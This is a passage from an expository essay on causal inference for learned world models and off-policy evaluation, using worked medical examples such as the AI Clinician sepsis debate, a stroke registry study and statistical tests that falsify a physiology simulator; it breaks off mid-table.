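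Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias. The program is scored on what happened, while its user needs to know what would happen under another choice. Cleaner data don't remove the bias, because the deaths were already counted correctly. The bias also differs from the problem that arises when healthcare costs stand in for medical need, since a tester could look for a better label there. Here the label was already the outcome doctors cared about, but it was recorded under different conditions from those the user needs to know about.

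Testing a program against past records may even penalise the useful answer. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and that 20% would die at home. A doctor considering sending one home needs the 20% figure. But a program that predicts 20% will seem to overestimate the risk fourfold when a tester compares it with the records, which show 5%.

Tal considers the objection that machine learning is meant to fit the associations in real data, and that a program which does so is accurate. That is a reasonable standard for a hospital that wants to know how many deaths to expect if its practices stay the same. It is the wrong standard for deciding whom to admit. (What Tal calls "counterfactual" here is mostly an interventional prediction.)

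Tal's remedy comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can provide. Physicists therefore vary the density of atoms in their clocks, work out how the clock would run at zero density, and include the uncertainty of that estimate in the clock's stated accuracy. Tal wants medical programs to report their accuracy in the same way, relative to what the user wants to know. This would be more honest than reporting only an AUC, but it is harder for hospitals than for physicists because doctors can't withhold intensive care from people with asthma to see what happens.

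### What a perfect trial leaves open

Randomisation deals with confounding and, if every kind of patient can receive either action, with coverage. It does not reveal individual counterfactuals, as the earlier trial with recovery rates of 70% and 60% showed, and can leave them completely uncertain. Suppose that in a very large trial of drugs A and B, half the patients given each drug survive. The choice of drug may make no difference to any patient, because half would survive on either drug and half would die on either, or it may determine whether each patient survives, because half would survive only on A and the other half only on B.

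Suppose half the patients in a trial's drug A group die, and so do half in its drug B group. The patients who died on drug A might also have died on drug B, or they might all have survived on it. A larger trial can't settle which is true, because both possibilities would produce a 50% death rate in each group, however many patients took part.

Measurements made before treatment sometimes reveal that the choice of drug matters. If every woman survived on A and every man on B, splitting the results by sex would show that the choice decides every case. But if every subgroup shows 50% survival on each drug, the choice could still matter, because the feature that separates the patients may be one that nobody measured.

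Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is normal. By their causal hierarchy theorem, complete knowledge of one of Pearl's levels leaves some questions at the next level unanswered for almost every structural causal model. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The step from records to interventions has no exceptions. For any model, we can build another that produces the same records but responds differently to some intervention, as with the two survival models. More data or computing power does not help if it adds only information from the lower level.

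Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem still allows causal inference. An analyst who also knows something about the causes, such as which variables affect which, can often work out the effect of an intervention from records. That knowledge has to come from outside the records. A related theorem shows that no one can certify a digital twin, a simulation of a particular real process, from observation alone.

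### How outcomes pair up within a case

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) applies these ideas to world models trained on factual transitions, which are records of a situation, the action taken in it and what followed. If there is no hidden confounder and coverage is good, these records determine the distribution of outcomes for each action, but not how the outcomes of different actions are related within a single case.

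The paper illustrates this with an outcome that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whichever of two actions the system takes. A hidden disturbance might affect the outcomes of both actions in the same way, so a case with an outcome of 0.9 under one action would also have had 0.9 under the other. Or it might affect them in opposite ways, so the other outcome would have been 0.1. Either way, the records for each action look the same.

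The paper proves that training a generative model on factual transitions doesn't justify using it to infer what would have happened under a different action. Such a model produces an outcome by transforming random noise. To infer the counterfactual, a developer would find the noise that reproduces what actually happened, keep it fixed and change the action. Suppose the noise is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the developer replaces each number r with 1 − r for one of the actions only. The model's predictions for that action would keep the same distribution, but the counterfactuals would change, even if the model predicts perfectly.

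Yang and colleagues prove the same limit for robots and show why it matters for safety. The average benefit of switching from one action to another depends only on the distribution of outcomes for each action. The probability that switching makes a case worse also depends on how the two actions' outcomes are paired within each case. In the trial with 50% survival on each drug, moving everyone from A to B harms no one if each patient would have the same outcome on either drug. If each patient would survive on only one of the drugs, the move kills half the patients and saves the other half. A program that simulates the drugs with separate random draws will put the probability of harm at 25% (0.5 × 0.5), which is wrong in both cases.

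### Whether more data would solve these problems

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that the diversity of training data limits how well a system can generalise in the physical world, while architecture and computing power affect only how efficiently developers approach that limit. It recommends starting from internet video, which is far more plentiful than recordings from robots.

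The argument is most convincing about coverage, because more varied data will usually include more actions in more situations. But according to the same article, the most important events, such as rare faults and safety-critical failures, may never appear in a fixed training dataset.

Whether data on more actions helps with confounding depends on why people took those actions. Data from a hundred more hospitals that treat only severe cases would not rule out either survival model. A single hospital that treated everyone could distinguish them, because Model 1 predicts 60% survival there and Model 2 predicts 75%. The comparison would require assuming that this hospital's patients resemble those at the others. Such assumptions are hard to check with internet video, which rarely shows what people knew or why they acted.

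Collecting more factual transitions does not solve the pairing problem. *Counterfactual World Models* states that world models trained on them cannot answer the individual question by themselves, "whatever their data or capacity". The usual formula, p(s′, o′, r | s, a), gives a separate distribution for each action but does not specify how outcomes under different actions pair up. This is easy to overlook because, as Zidan and colleagues report, AI researchers increasingly think of world models as simulators that support counterfactual reasoning.

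### Assumptions that close the gaps

Developers can get further by adding an assumption about how the world works. Four are common.

| Assumption | What it makes possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden confounder, with good coverage | Interventional predictions from records | A program chose each drug by lottery, with odds that depended only on recorded features |
| Known mechanism | Interventional predictions and individual counterfactuals | A simulator replays the same gust of wind with a different steering command |
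| Deterministic dynamics, with the whole state recorded | Individual counterfactuals from interventional predictions | A chess move from a given position always leads to the same next position |
| Monotone effects | Individual counterfactuals from interventional predictions | Drug A never harms a patient who would have recovered on drug B |

A developer whose software chose the recorded actions may know from the code that there is no hidden confounder. If people chose the actions, someone has to argue that the log contains everything relevant that those people saw.

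When the situation and the action completely determine the outcome, there is no hidden randomness to match between the action taken and the alternative, so a correct interventional prediction is also the individual counterfactual. The record must also include the whole state, which is hard to achieve outside games and software. A car's log, for example, may contain its speed and steering angle but omit a patch of ice.

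Effects are monotone if, for example, drug A never does worse than drug B for anyone. In the trial with 50% survival on each drug, this would mean that the choice of drug doesn't change whether any patient survives. For outcomes on a scale, the usual version of the assumption is that each case keeps its rank, so a patient whose survival time is in the lowest tenth on drug A would also be in the lowest tenth on drug B. Factual data can't confirm either version, because both are about how a patient's outcomes on the two drugs are paired, and each patient's outcome is observed on only one drug.

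For physical systems, *Counterfactual World Models* makes another assumption, that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. Its example is a boat in an unseen current. Suppose the world model predicts that heading east will take the boat 20 metres east and heading north will take it 20 metres north. The boat heads east and ends up 17 metres east and 4 metres north of where it started. The current must have pushed it 3 metres west and 4 metres north. If the current would have given it the same push while heading north, the boat would have ended up 3 metres west and 24 metres north.

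The correction is exact when the effects of the action and the disturbance add together. Otherwise, its error depends on how much they interact. For smooth motion under separate forces, the paper proves a bound on this error, relative to the variation the disturbance causes, that shrinks with the square of the time step when steps are short. In four simulated environments, the predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes without the correction and 86–96% with it. The researchers could measure this because a simulator can repeat the same disturbance under another action.

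The correction can fail when objects collide or when the disturbance changes the strength of the command, as a worn motor does. If ordinary records show that outcomes are much more spread out under one action than under another, the disturbance can't be adding the same amount to both, so the correction may fail. But equal spreads don't prove that the correction is safe. In the example with outcomes of 0.9 and 0.1, the spreads are identical, yet the correction's average squared error is four times what it would be if we ignored the observed outcome and predicted the average.

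### What a planner needs to know

A planner chooses before it can observe the disturbance. To pick the action with the best expected result, it needs an interventional prediction for each action it is considering. It needs the same predictions to keep the chance of a collision below a limit, because that chance is defined separately for each manoeuvre. In the trial with 50% survival on each drug, a planner that judges the drugs only by how many patients survive should rate them equally, whichever patients would survive on each.

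Learning from mistakes doesn't necessarily require more than interventional prediction, which means predicting what will happen if the system takes a given action. A robot whose push fails may raise its estimate of the block's weight and push harder next time. Its prediction for the next push is still interventional.

Individual counterfactuals are needed when a rule limits how many people a change may make worse off, or when an investigator asks whether a failure came from a bad decision or bad luck. *Counterfactual World Models* tested the related task of finding, after an event, an action that would have reached the goal under the same disturbance. Its method succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had a perfect model of the simulator but no information about the outcome.

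A carmaker that claims its car would have avoided a particular crash by braking earlier is making a claim about an action that was not taken. It has to state what it assumes about the road surface and the other driver in that crash, and a good average result from a thousand test drives can't replace those assumptions.

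## Estimating a new policy from records of past decisions

A hospital choosing a prescribing policy needs to know how patients would do on average, which is easier to estimate than what would have happened in one particular case. It may be able to estimate that average from existing records, before any doctor follows the new policy. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, which uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how well another would do.

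*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) sorts most of the methods into three families: importance sampling, the direct method and doubly robust estimates. All three need a log with good coverage and no hidden confounder. They differ in their other requirements and in whether the analyst gets any warning when they fail.

### Reweighting past cases

Suppose a program randomly assigned drug A to 80% of patients and drug B to 20%, and the hospital recorded 1,000 cases. Of these patients, 400 were over 70. The hospital now wants to evaluate a policy that gives drug B to patients over 70 and drug A to everyone else.

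In the log, 80 of the older patients got drug B, and 48 of them recovered (60%). Of the 600 younger patients, 480 got drug A, and 384 of them recovered (80%). These 560 patients got the drug that the new policy would have given them. Their overall recovery rate is 77%, but this is too high an estimate for the new policy, because younger patients make up 86% of this group and only 60% of all patients.

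Importance sampling corrects the mix by giving each case a weight:

w = π_new(a | x) / π_log(a | x)

Here π(a | x) is the probability that a policy takes action a for a patient with recorded features x. An older patient who got drug B has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, so she stands in for five older patients. A younger patient who got drug A has a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. The other 440 patients have a weight of zero, because the new policy would never have given them the drug they got. The estimate is the weighted average of the outcomes r over all n cases:

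estimate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢrᵢ

This gives (5 × 48 + 1.25 × 384)/1,000, or 72%, as we'd expect if the recovery rate is 60% for 40% of patients and 80% for the rest.

The method also needs correct probabilities for the logged actions. A developer whose software ran the lottery can read them from the code. If doctors chose the drugs, an analyst has to estimate the probabilities from the records, and mistakes can badly distort the result. An analyst who wrongly believed that older patients got drug B only 10% of the time would give each older patient who got it a weight of 10 and estimate a recovery rate of 96%.

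Poor coverage causes a different problem. In the earlier example, patients with kidney failure never got drug B in the log but would under the new policy. Each of them therefore has a weight of zero, so the estimate is calculated as if none of them had recovered.

The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This reduces the effect of chance in the lottery. If 100 older patients had happened to get drug B instead of 80, with the same recovery rate, the ordinary estimate would have been 78% and the self-normalised one 71%. The self-normalised estimate has a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows, and it always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes. But it hides poor coverage, because it would leave out the patients with kidney failure and describe only the others. If only one patient in the log had a weight above zero, the estimate would equal that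 patient's outcome.

### Predicting outcomes instead of reweighting them

In the direct method, the analyst fits a model to the log to predict the outcome from the patient's features and the drug. The analyst then uses the model to predict every patient's outcome under the new policy and averages the predictions. This method needs no weights, but the model has to predict the outcomes of the new policy's actions accurately.

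In the same log, suppose 50% of older patients recovered on drug A and 60% of younger ones recovered on drug B. Drug B is then 10 percentage points better for older patients and 20 points worse for younger ones. A simple model might assume that the difference between the drugs is the same at every age. Fitted to this log by least squares, it estimates that drug B is 8 points worse for everyone. It predicts that 45.6% of older patients will recover on drug B and 77.6% of younger ones on drug A, so the estimate for the new policy is 64.8%. A larger log wouldn't correct the error, because it comes from the model's assumption.

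The direct method extrapolates where coverage is missing. If all the patients with kidney failure in the records received drug A, the model will still output a recovery rate for such patients on drug B, and nobody can tell from that rate alone whether it is based on hundreds of cases or none.

A doubly robust estimate starts with the direct estimate and uses the weights to correct the model's errors:

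estimate = direct estimate + (1/n) × Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − predicted outcomeᵢ)

In the example, the model's prediction was 14.4 points too low for older patients on drug B and 2.4 points too low for younger patients on drug A. The weighted correction is 0.4 × 14.4 + 0.6 × 2.4, or 7.2 points, which brings the estimate back to 72%.

With enough data, this estimate is right if either the weights or the model is right. It can still be badly wrong if both are wrong, and it doesn't protect against a hidden confounder, which would distort both.

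### Why long sequences use up the data

When a patient needs a series of decisions, her weight is the product of the weights at every step. These products soon become very unequal. Suppose the old policy chose each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the new policy picks one of them with probability 0.9. The weight at each step is either 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 or 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average weight is 1, but the average squared weight is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2², or 1.64. Over 20 independent steps, the average squared product is 1.64²⁰, or about 19,800.

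Analysts turn this into an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give roughly the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is about 364 for the 1,000 patients in the one-step example. For long logs, it is close to the number of records divided by the average squared weight. A log of 100,000 trajectories, each 20 steps long, therefore carries about as much information as five trajectories gathered under the new policy.

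This happens because the log rarely contains the trajectories that matter most. About 12% of the new policy's trajectories would take the favoured action at all 20 steps (0.9²⁰). In the log, about one in a million trajectories does so (0.5²⁰), so there is only about a 9% chance that 100,000 records contain one. If one does appear, its weight is about 127,000 and it dominates the estimate. If none appears, the effective sample size calculated from the log will be too high, because the calculation omits the largest weights. The problem is worse for a policy that always picks the same action, because only these one-in-a-million trajectories have any weight.

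### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation extends the direct method to sequences of decisions and avoids multiplying weights. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected total reward if the system takes action a in situation s and follows the new policy from then on. An analyst can compute this estimate by working backwards through the sequence.

Take a treatment with two decisions. The analyst first fits a model that predicts survival from the situation and the action at the second decision. She then goes back to the first decision and looks at the situation each patient reached after it. Suppose that, for one patient, the new policy would next choose drug A with probability 0.9, and the model predicts 80% survival on drug A and 60% on drug B. Her expected survival if the new policy takes over is 78% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60%). The analyst uses this figure in place of her recorded outcome, which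 partly reflects what her doctors did next. Fitting a second model to these figures gives Q for the first decision. In general, the value to be fitted is

r + γ × Σ π_new(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, the sum runs over the possible next actions a′, and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less.

Fitted Q-evaluation requires the recorded situation to contain everything about the patient's past that affects what happens next, and the fitted model to be flexible enough to represent the true Q. If the model isn't flexible enough, errors at late decisions carry over into the values fitted at earlier ones. The resulting estimate usually varies much less than an importance-sampling estimate. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, note that AI researchers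 have come to favour fitted Q-evaluation after large simulation studies found low errors. But an estimate can vary little and still be wrong, and where the records don't cover the new policy's choices, the method extrapolates without any visible warning.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical use of these methods is the AI Clinician, a program for treating sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Intensive-care doctors give these patients fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but often disagree about the doses. The developers trained the program on 17,083 admissions from a Boston hospital. They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and grouped the doses into 25 combinations. They set the reward at +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The program then computed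 the policy with the highest expected reward.

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) reported that the program's treatments had a value "on average reliably higher" than the doctors'. The developers built 500 versions, used self-normalised importance sampling to pick the most promising one, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the program and 56.9 for the doctors. The death rate was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the program's suggestions. Imperial College London, which led the work, announced it under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

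The size of the estimate is a reason for caution. Each percentage point of mortality corresponds to 2 points of reward, so a gap of 27.6 implies a death rate about 14 percentage points lower, or more once we allow for discounting. Only 16.4% of the patients in the test hospitals died in hospital. For the estimate to be right, changing the doses of two treatments would have to have prevented most of those deaths.

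The comparison by dose is weak evidence too. The sickest patients tend to need extreme doses, which are far from almost any moderate recommendation. Their deaths would make departing from the program's advice look dangerous even if the advice were useless.

The importance-sampling estimate has the horizon problem. The developers softened the program's policy so that it took the suggested action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. This kept every patient's weight above zero, but a single disagreement still made the weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match on an equally common action. In the Boston data, patients had about 14 steps on average. If doctors had a 50% chance of choosing the suggested doses at each step, independently of earlier steps, they would match the policy at all 14 steps for about one patient in 16,000, or about five in the whole test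 set. Real doctors' choices are related from step to step, so full matches are probably more common, but many will involve stable patients whose treatment hardly changed.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the original paper's figures, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argue that the weighting discards the difficult cases. When a very ill patient dies despite good care, her death counts against the doctors but has almost no effect on the program's score if the program would have treated her differently.

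This wouldn't bias the estimate if the records had good coverage, because the few very ill patients who got no drugs would have large weights and represent the rest. But doctors rarely leave severe sepsis untreated, so self-normalised importance sampling evaluates the no-drug policy mainly on mild cases, just as it left out the patients with kidney failure in the earlier example.

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agree that the score for giving no drugs reflects only the healthiest patients, but deny that this is true of the score for their program, which recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. This is a good answer to the charge that the program scored well by withholding treatment. But they also concede that their evaluation method can give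 a high score to a policy no hospital would adopt, so the program's high score is not strong evidence that its policy is good.

Komorowski and colleagues also checked coverage and found that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the suggested treatment. This check is useful, but it applies to one step at a time, and in the other 237 states 5% or fewer had received that treatment. They also simulated patients under the doctors' policy, which produced a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. The simulation tests the model's forecasts under existing treatment, but not its predictions for different doses.

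They also object to a partial reproduction by Jeter and colleagues, in which a similar program recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. The objection is fair, because Jeter and colleagues used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and built their own model with one-hour steps. Its recommendation for one patient can't show what the original program would have recommended.

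In the same reply, the developers called the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. The 2018 paper had said the program would need testing in clinical trials. A later experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used the program's dose suggestions in 24 patient scenarios. Such an experiment can show how advice changes what doctors prescribe, but not whether more patients survive.

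### Checking whether the weights make patients comparable

Researchers have kept using the AI Clinician's data and set-up, so its problems matter beyond one program. Spear and colleagues tested a version of it for covariate balance, a standard check in medical statistics.

Suppose there is a single decision, between drugs A and B. Patients on drug A have an average age of 60, those on drug B an average of 75, and all patients together an average of 65. An analyst estimates each patient's chance of getting the drug she got, and weights her by one divided by that chance. If the estimates are right, the weighted average age in each group should be about 65, and the weighted average of every other recorded feature should also be close to its average for all patients. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of up to 0.25 standard deviations is acceptable. Balance is necessary for a sound comparison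 but not sufficient, because there could still be a hidden confounder.

To evaluate a sequence of decisions, the analyst has to compare patients who received different sequences. With 25 possible actions, there are 625 sequences after two steps and 15,625 after three, nearly as many as there were patients in the AI Clinician's training data. Spear and colleagues found that, in held-out data, weighting improved the balance between groups only for the first two of up to 18 steps. After that, the weighted groups were typically less alike than the unweighted ones. When they considered only fluids, which left five possible actions, the improvement lasted four steps.

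Balance also missed the 0.25 threshold, but this is less informative because the researchers divided differences by a standard error instead of the usual standard deviation, which makes the numbers larger. They acknowledge that the threshold may not apply to their measure.

Their most useful finding for other analysts is that two common ways of limiting extreme weights, capping them and using the self-normalised form, each made balance appear to improve at every step. With capping, for example, every weight reaches the cap late in a long sequence, so all patients count equally and the weighted comparison becomes the same as the unweighted one. An analyst who caps the weights before checking balance can therefore get a reassuring result because the data have run out.

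Spear and colleagues leave open whether the sepsis studies are biased or the check is too noisy for long sequences. They also had to build their own models of how doctors chose treatments, and better models might balance the groups for longer. The check doesn't test fitted Q-evaluation directly, since that method doesn't use weights. But it shows how quickly comparable patients run out, after which fitted Q-evaluation has to rely on its model.

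### A gain that depended on the definition of success

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied a treatment with only two decision points, so the horizon was not the main difficulty. The data came from 44,894 stroke patients in a Korean registry. The programs chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent clots or lower cholesterol, and the study used fitted Q-evaluation to compare their policies with what doctors had prescribed.

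Rhee first tried five families of learning algorithm with the same reward, and none showed convincing evidence of an improvement. The next step was to vary the reward, using one algorithm. There were 14 designs in all, most of them based on the patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The six main designs gave these results:

| What the reward measured | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
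|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
| Disability at three months, relative to what was expected on arrival | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 |
| The same, with a penalty for unexpected early deterioration | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 |
| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 |
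| Disability at one year, relative to what was expected on arrival | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

Even the gain in the second row is only about 0.06 of a point on the disability scale, since one point is worth 0.167 in these units. The gain also disappears when the reward measures how much better or worse patients did than a model had predicted from their condition on arrival. Yet a researcher could easily have published it as a success, because its p-value is 0.0002.

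Sicker patients get more intensive treatment and also end up more disabled, so a reward based on final disability partly measures how ill they were to begin with. In the evaluation, this can look like an effect of treatment. Rhee calls this problem reward-embedded confounding.

A patient's expected disability on arrival is the same whichever drug she gets afterwards, so subtracting it from the reward should change the value of every policy by the same amount and leave the gap between any two policies unchanged. Instead, the gap nearly vanished, which suggests that fitted Q-evaluation had not fully adjusted for how ill the patients were. Some of the change may also be due to the algorithm learning a new policy for each reward, or to other differences in the three-month rewards.

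Rhee also calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The E-value for the second row was high, at 18.37, but the calculation divided the gain by its standard error, so even a tiny gain can get a high E-value if the estimate is precise. E-values also cover only unrecorded factors, and the illness that distorted this estimate was recorded.

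Other methods would have been worse. Importance sampling had an effective sample size of 0.21%, or about 94 of the 44,894 patients. The learning algorithms' own Q-values, which some studies report as results, exaggerated the gain by a factor of 5 to 131 compared with fitted Q-evaluation. Such exaggeration is common because an algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick actions it has overvalued.

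The study has limits. Subtracting expected disability may remove some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate. The hospitals already followed treatment guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. With 14 reward designs, a careless analyst could have claimed success if just one looked good. However, two separate analyses support the negative result. One estimated the treatment effect without reinforcement learning and found only a very small benefit, and the other found no significant reduction in repeat strokes.

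Rhee proposes a checklist that includes fitted Q-evaluation, an effective sample size of at least 10%, a test of the reward like the one above, and a comparison with simpler causal methods. Nobody has yet validated the checklist on other data. Testing the reward is its most practical suggestion, because the test needs no new patients and can overturn a result that looks statistically secure.

### Filling gaps with predicted outcomes

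None of these checks supplies the missing cases. One remedy that researchers are testing is to ask experts what would probably have happened under an action missing from the log. For a patient who received 20 units of potassium, a doctor might estimate what her blood potassium would have been after 40 units. Researchers call such an estimate a counterfactual annotation. Doctors' time is expensive, so Mandyam and colleagues asked language models for the estimates instead.

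The researchers gave five models a summary of each patient's condition, with guidance from a medical reference work, and asked them to predict the patient's potassium or sodium level after a different dose. A formula turned each predicted level into a reward, which was highest within the normal range. The researchers then added these predictions to the recorded cases and applied the direct method.

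To test the result, they split the patients into two groups, estimated the value of the second group's treatment policy from the first group's records, and compared the estimate with the second group's actual average reward. When the groups were men and women, whose doses were similar, there was little to improve. The annotations helped most when the records covered patients on low doses and the policy being evaluated gave high ones, reducing the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. The benefit levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium, by which point the combined data contained all the doses in nearly equal numbers. Pooling the predictions of two language models did no better than using the better one alone.

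These are large improvements, but the test is favorable to the method in one respect. The researchers checked the language models' accuracy on the doses that patients received, because only those have a laboratory result, but the annotations concern the other doses. The final comparison is also indirect, since patients who got high doses may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their results.

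The task was also favourable because it involved a single decision, followed within hours by one measurement that medical knowledge predicts fairly well. Predicting survival after days of intensive care is much harder, and a language model trained on medical writing may repeat the confounded associations in it. Annotations fill a gap in coverage with another model's predictions, so someone still has to validate that model.

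### The best case: recommenders that randomise

Off-policy evaluation works best when software makes many small, separate decisions and randomises some of them. For example, a news website might choose one of ten articles for the top of its page. For a small share of visitors, it picks the article at random and records the visitor's features, the article, the probability of choosing it and whether the visitor clicked.

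This log has no hidden confounder, because the random choice didn't depend on anything about the visitor. Every article had a 10% chance of being shown to each visitor, so coverage is complete and the weights are exact. Each trajectory has only one step. A new policy will agree with about 100,000 of a million random choices. If 5% of those visitors clicked, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.14 percentage points. The site can evaluate hundreds of policies on the same log, but the best score will be partly luck, so the site can then confirm the winner in a live test.

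To do this, the site has to show some visitors articles they don't want. A hospital can rarely do the equivalent unless doctors have no reason to prefer one treatment over another.

Even a website loses these advantages when its decisions become more complicated. If it shows an ordered list of five articles chosen from 20, there are 1,860,480 possible lists. Among a million visits with randomly chosen lists, on average fewer than one would show exactly the list the new policy would have chosen for that visitor. Analysts then have to make assumptions about how readers respond to lists, for instance that a click on one article doesn't depend on the others. Long-term effects are even harder to estimate. A sensational headline may attract a click but drive the reader away by the next month, and analysts can't detect that from a log of single visits.

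## Refuting a model that past records cannot confirm

The standard methods for estimating a new policy's value from a log assume that the log has no hidden confounder, which is often hard to defend when people chose the recorded actions. Even without this assumption, records can show that some models are wrong, and *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for doing so.

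A digital twin is interventionally correct if, for every starting condition x₀ and every sequence of actions a, its simulated futures have the same distribution that real cases starting from x₀ would have if someone took those actions. A correct twin doesn't have to predict what will happen to any one patient. If 70% of patients with the same starting condition would survive on a given sequence of treatments, about 70% of the twin's runs should end in survival. Interventional correctness is enough for choosing a policy, including one that reacts to new measurements along the way.

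They prove that observational data can't certify a twin as correct in this sense without further assumptions. If some cases did not receive a sequence of actions, different responses to that sequence can fit the same log, as with the two models of the hospital's survival records, and a twin can't match all of those responses. Randomising the actions, for example, would make certification possible in principle.

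Cornish and colleagues therefore try to refute the twin. They look for statements that must be true if the twin is correct, then use the records to check whether any are false.

### Worst-case bounds

These statements come from a calculation that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Take the hospital that treated 500 of its 1,000 patients, of whom 60% survived, and left 500 untreated, of whom 80% survived. As *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* explains, the calculation splits the survival rate under a policy of treating everyone into two parts:

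P(Y(1) = 1) = P(treated) × P(Y(1) = 1 | treated) + P(untreated) × P(Y(1) = 1 | untreated)

Here Y(1) is a patient's outcome with treatment. The records supply everything except the last term, the share of untreated patients who would have survived with treatment. That share must be between 0 and 1, so the survival rate if every patient were treated must be between 30% (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0) and 80% (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1).

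A twin that predicts 85% survival if doctors treat everyone is wrong, whatever guided the doctors' choices. The two models that fitted these records predicted 60% and 75%. Both remain possible, although they imply opposite policies.

The interval is 50 percentage points wide because half the patients went untreated. We know whether each treated patient survived, but each untreated patient could count as either a death or a survival. For a yes-or-no outcome, the width always equals the share of cases in which people did not take the action. If doctors had treated 95% of patients, the interval would be 5 points wide.

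By the same calculation, treating no one gives a survival rate between 40% and 90%. Treating everyone could therefore lower survival by as much as 60 percentage points or raise it by as much as 40. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes such bounds on an effect as often uninteresting in practice because they often include zero. Without further assumptions, bounds on a survival effect always include zero. A hospital can't use them to choose between the two policies, but it can use them to reject a twin whose predictions fall outside them.

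Analysts can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each one narrows them. Suppose the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it. The 80% of untreated patients who survived would then also have survived with treatment, so treating everyone would save at least 70% of patients (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8). This rules out the model that predicts 60%, but only because that model has the treatment killing some patients who would otherwise have lived. The records can't confirm the assumption that this never happens.

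### Using what happens along the way

The bounds are wider for long sequences of actions because few patients receive any particular sequence. Cornish and colleagues narrow the bounds by considering only patients whose condition develops in a certain way.

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with sepsis, and doctors give 950 of them fluids in the first hour. An hour later, 200 of the 950 still have low blood pressure. Doctors give a vasopressor to 180 of these 200 and to 20 of the other 750. In all, 200 of the 1,000 patients receive fluids and then a vasopressor, so the bounds on survival under that sequence are 80 percentage points wide.

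An analyst may want bounds only for patients whose blood pressure would still be low after fluids. The 200 with low readings belong in this group, but nobody knows which of the 50 patients who got no fluids do. Manski's original bounds can't be calculated for such a group, but Cornish and colleagues prove that keeping all 50 still gives valid bounds. The sequence then occurred in 180 of 250 cases, or 72%, and the width of the bounds falls to 28 points. They also prove that tighter bounds require further assumptions.

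The tester compares them with the twin's runs in which simulated blood pressure stays low after fluids. Both sides of the comparison are estimates, so each needs a margin of error. For survival, the test uses

margin = √(ln(2/α) / 2n),

where n is the number of records or runs and α is the accepted risk of a false rejection. With α at 5% and 1,000 of each, both margins are about 4.3 points. In the earlier example, a prediction of 85% would then be too close to the upper bound of 80% for the test to reject it. About 3,000 records and 3,000 runs would be enough.

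### Testing a simulator of the human body

Cornish and colleagues applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator whose developers had checked it against medical literature and expert opinion. The real data were 11,677 records of sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care at a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012. The researchers used hourly measurements from each patient's first four hours in intensive care. They sorted doses of fluids and vasopressors into 25 combinations, as the AI Clinician's developers had done.

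The researchers set aside 583 patients to choose the hypotheses. Each hypothesis concerned the average of one measurement, such as heart rate, in a group of patients after a particular sequence of treatments. The groups were defined by sex, age and whether the measurement was high or low at each hour. For each of the 721 combinations of measurement, treatment sequence and group, the researchers tested whether Pulse's average was too low and whether it was too high, making 1,442 hypotheses.

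The bounds need a lowest and highest possible value, so the researchers clipped each measurement to the 20th and 80th percentiles among matching patients they had set aside. They then ran 26,115 simulations, starting from the conditions of the other 11,094 patients. They corrected for the number of tests to keep the chance of any false rejection at or below 5%.

The test rejected 85 hypotheses. The paper's text reports rejections for 10 physiological quantities, but its tables show nine under the new bounds. (A tenth, arterial oxygen pressure, had a rejection only under Manski's original bounds.) Most of the rejections involved these four:

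| Measurement | Hypotheses rejected | Error in Pulse's average |
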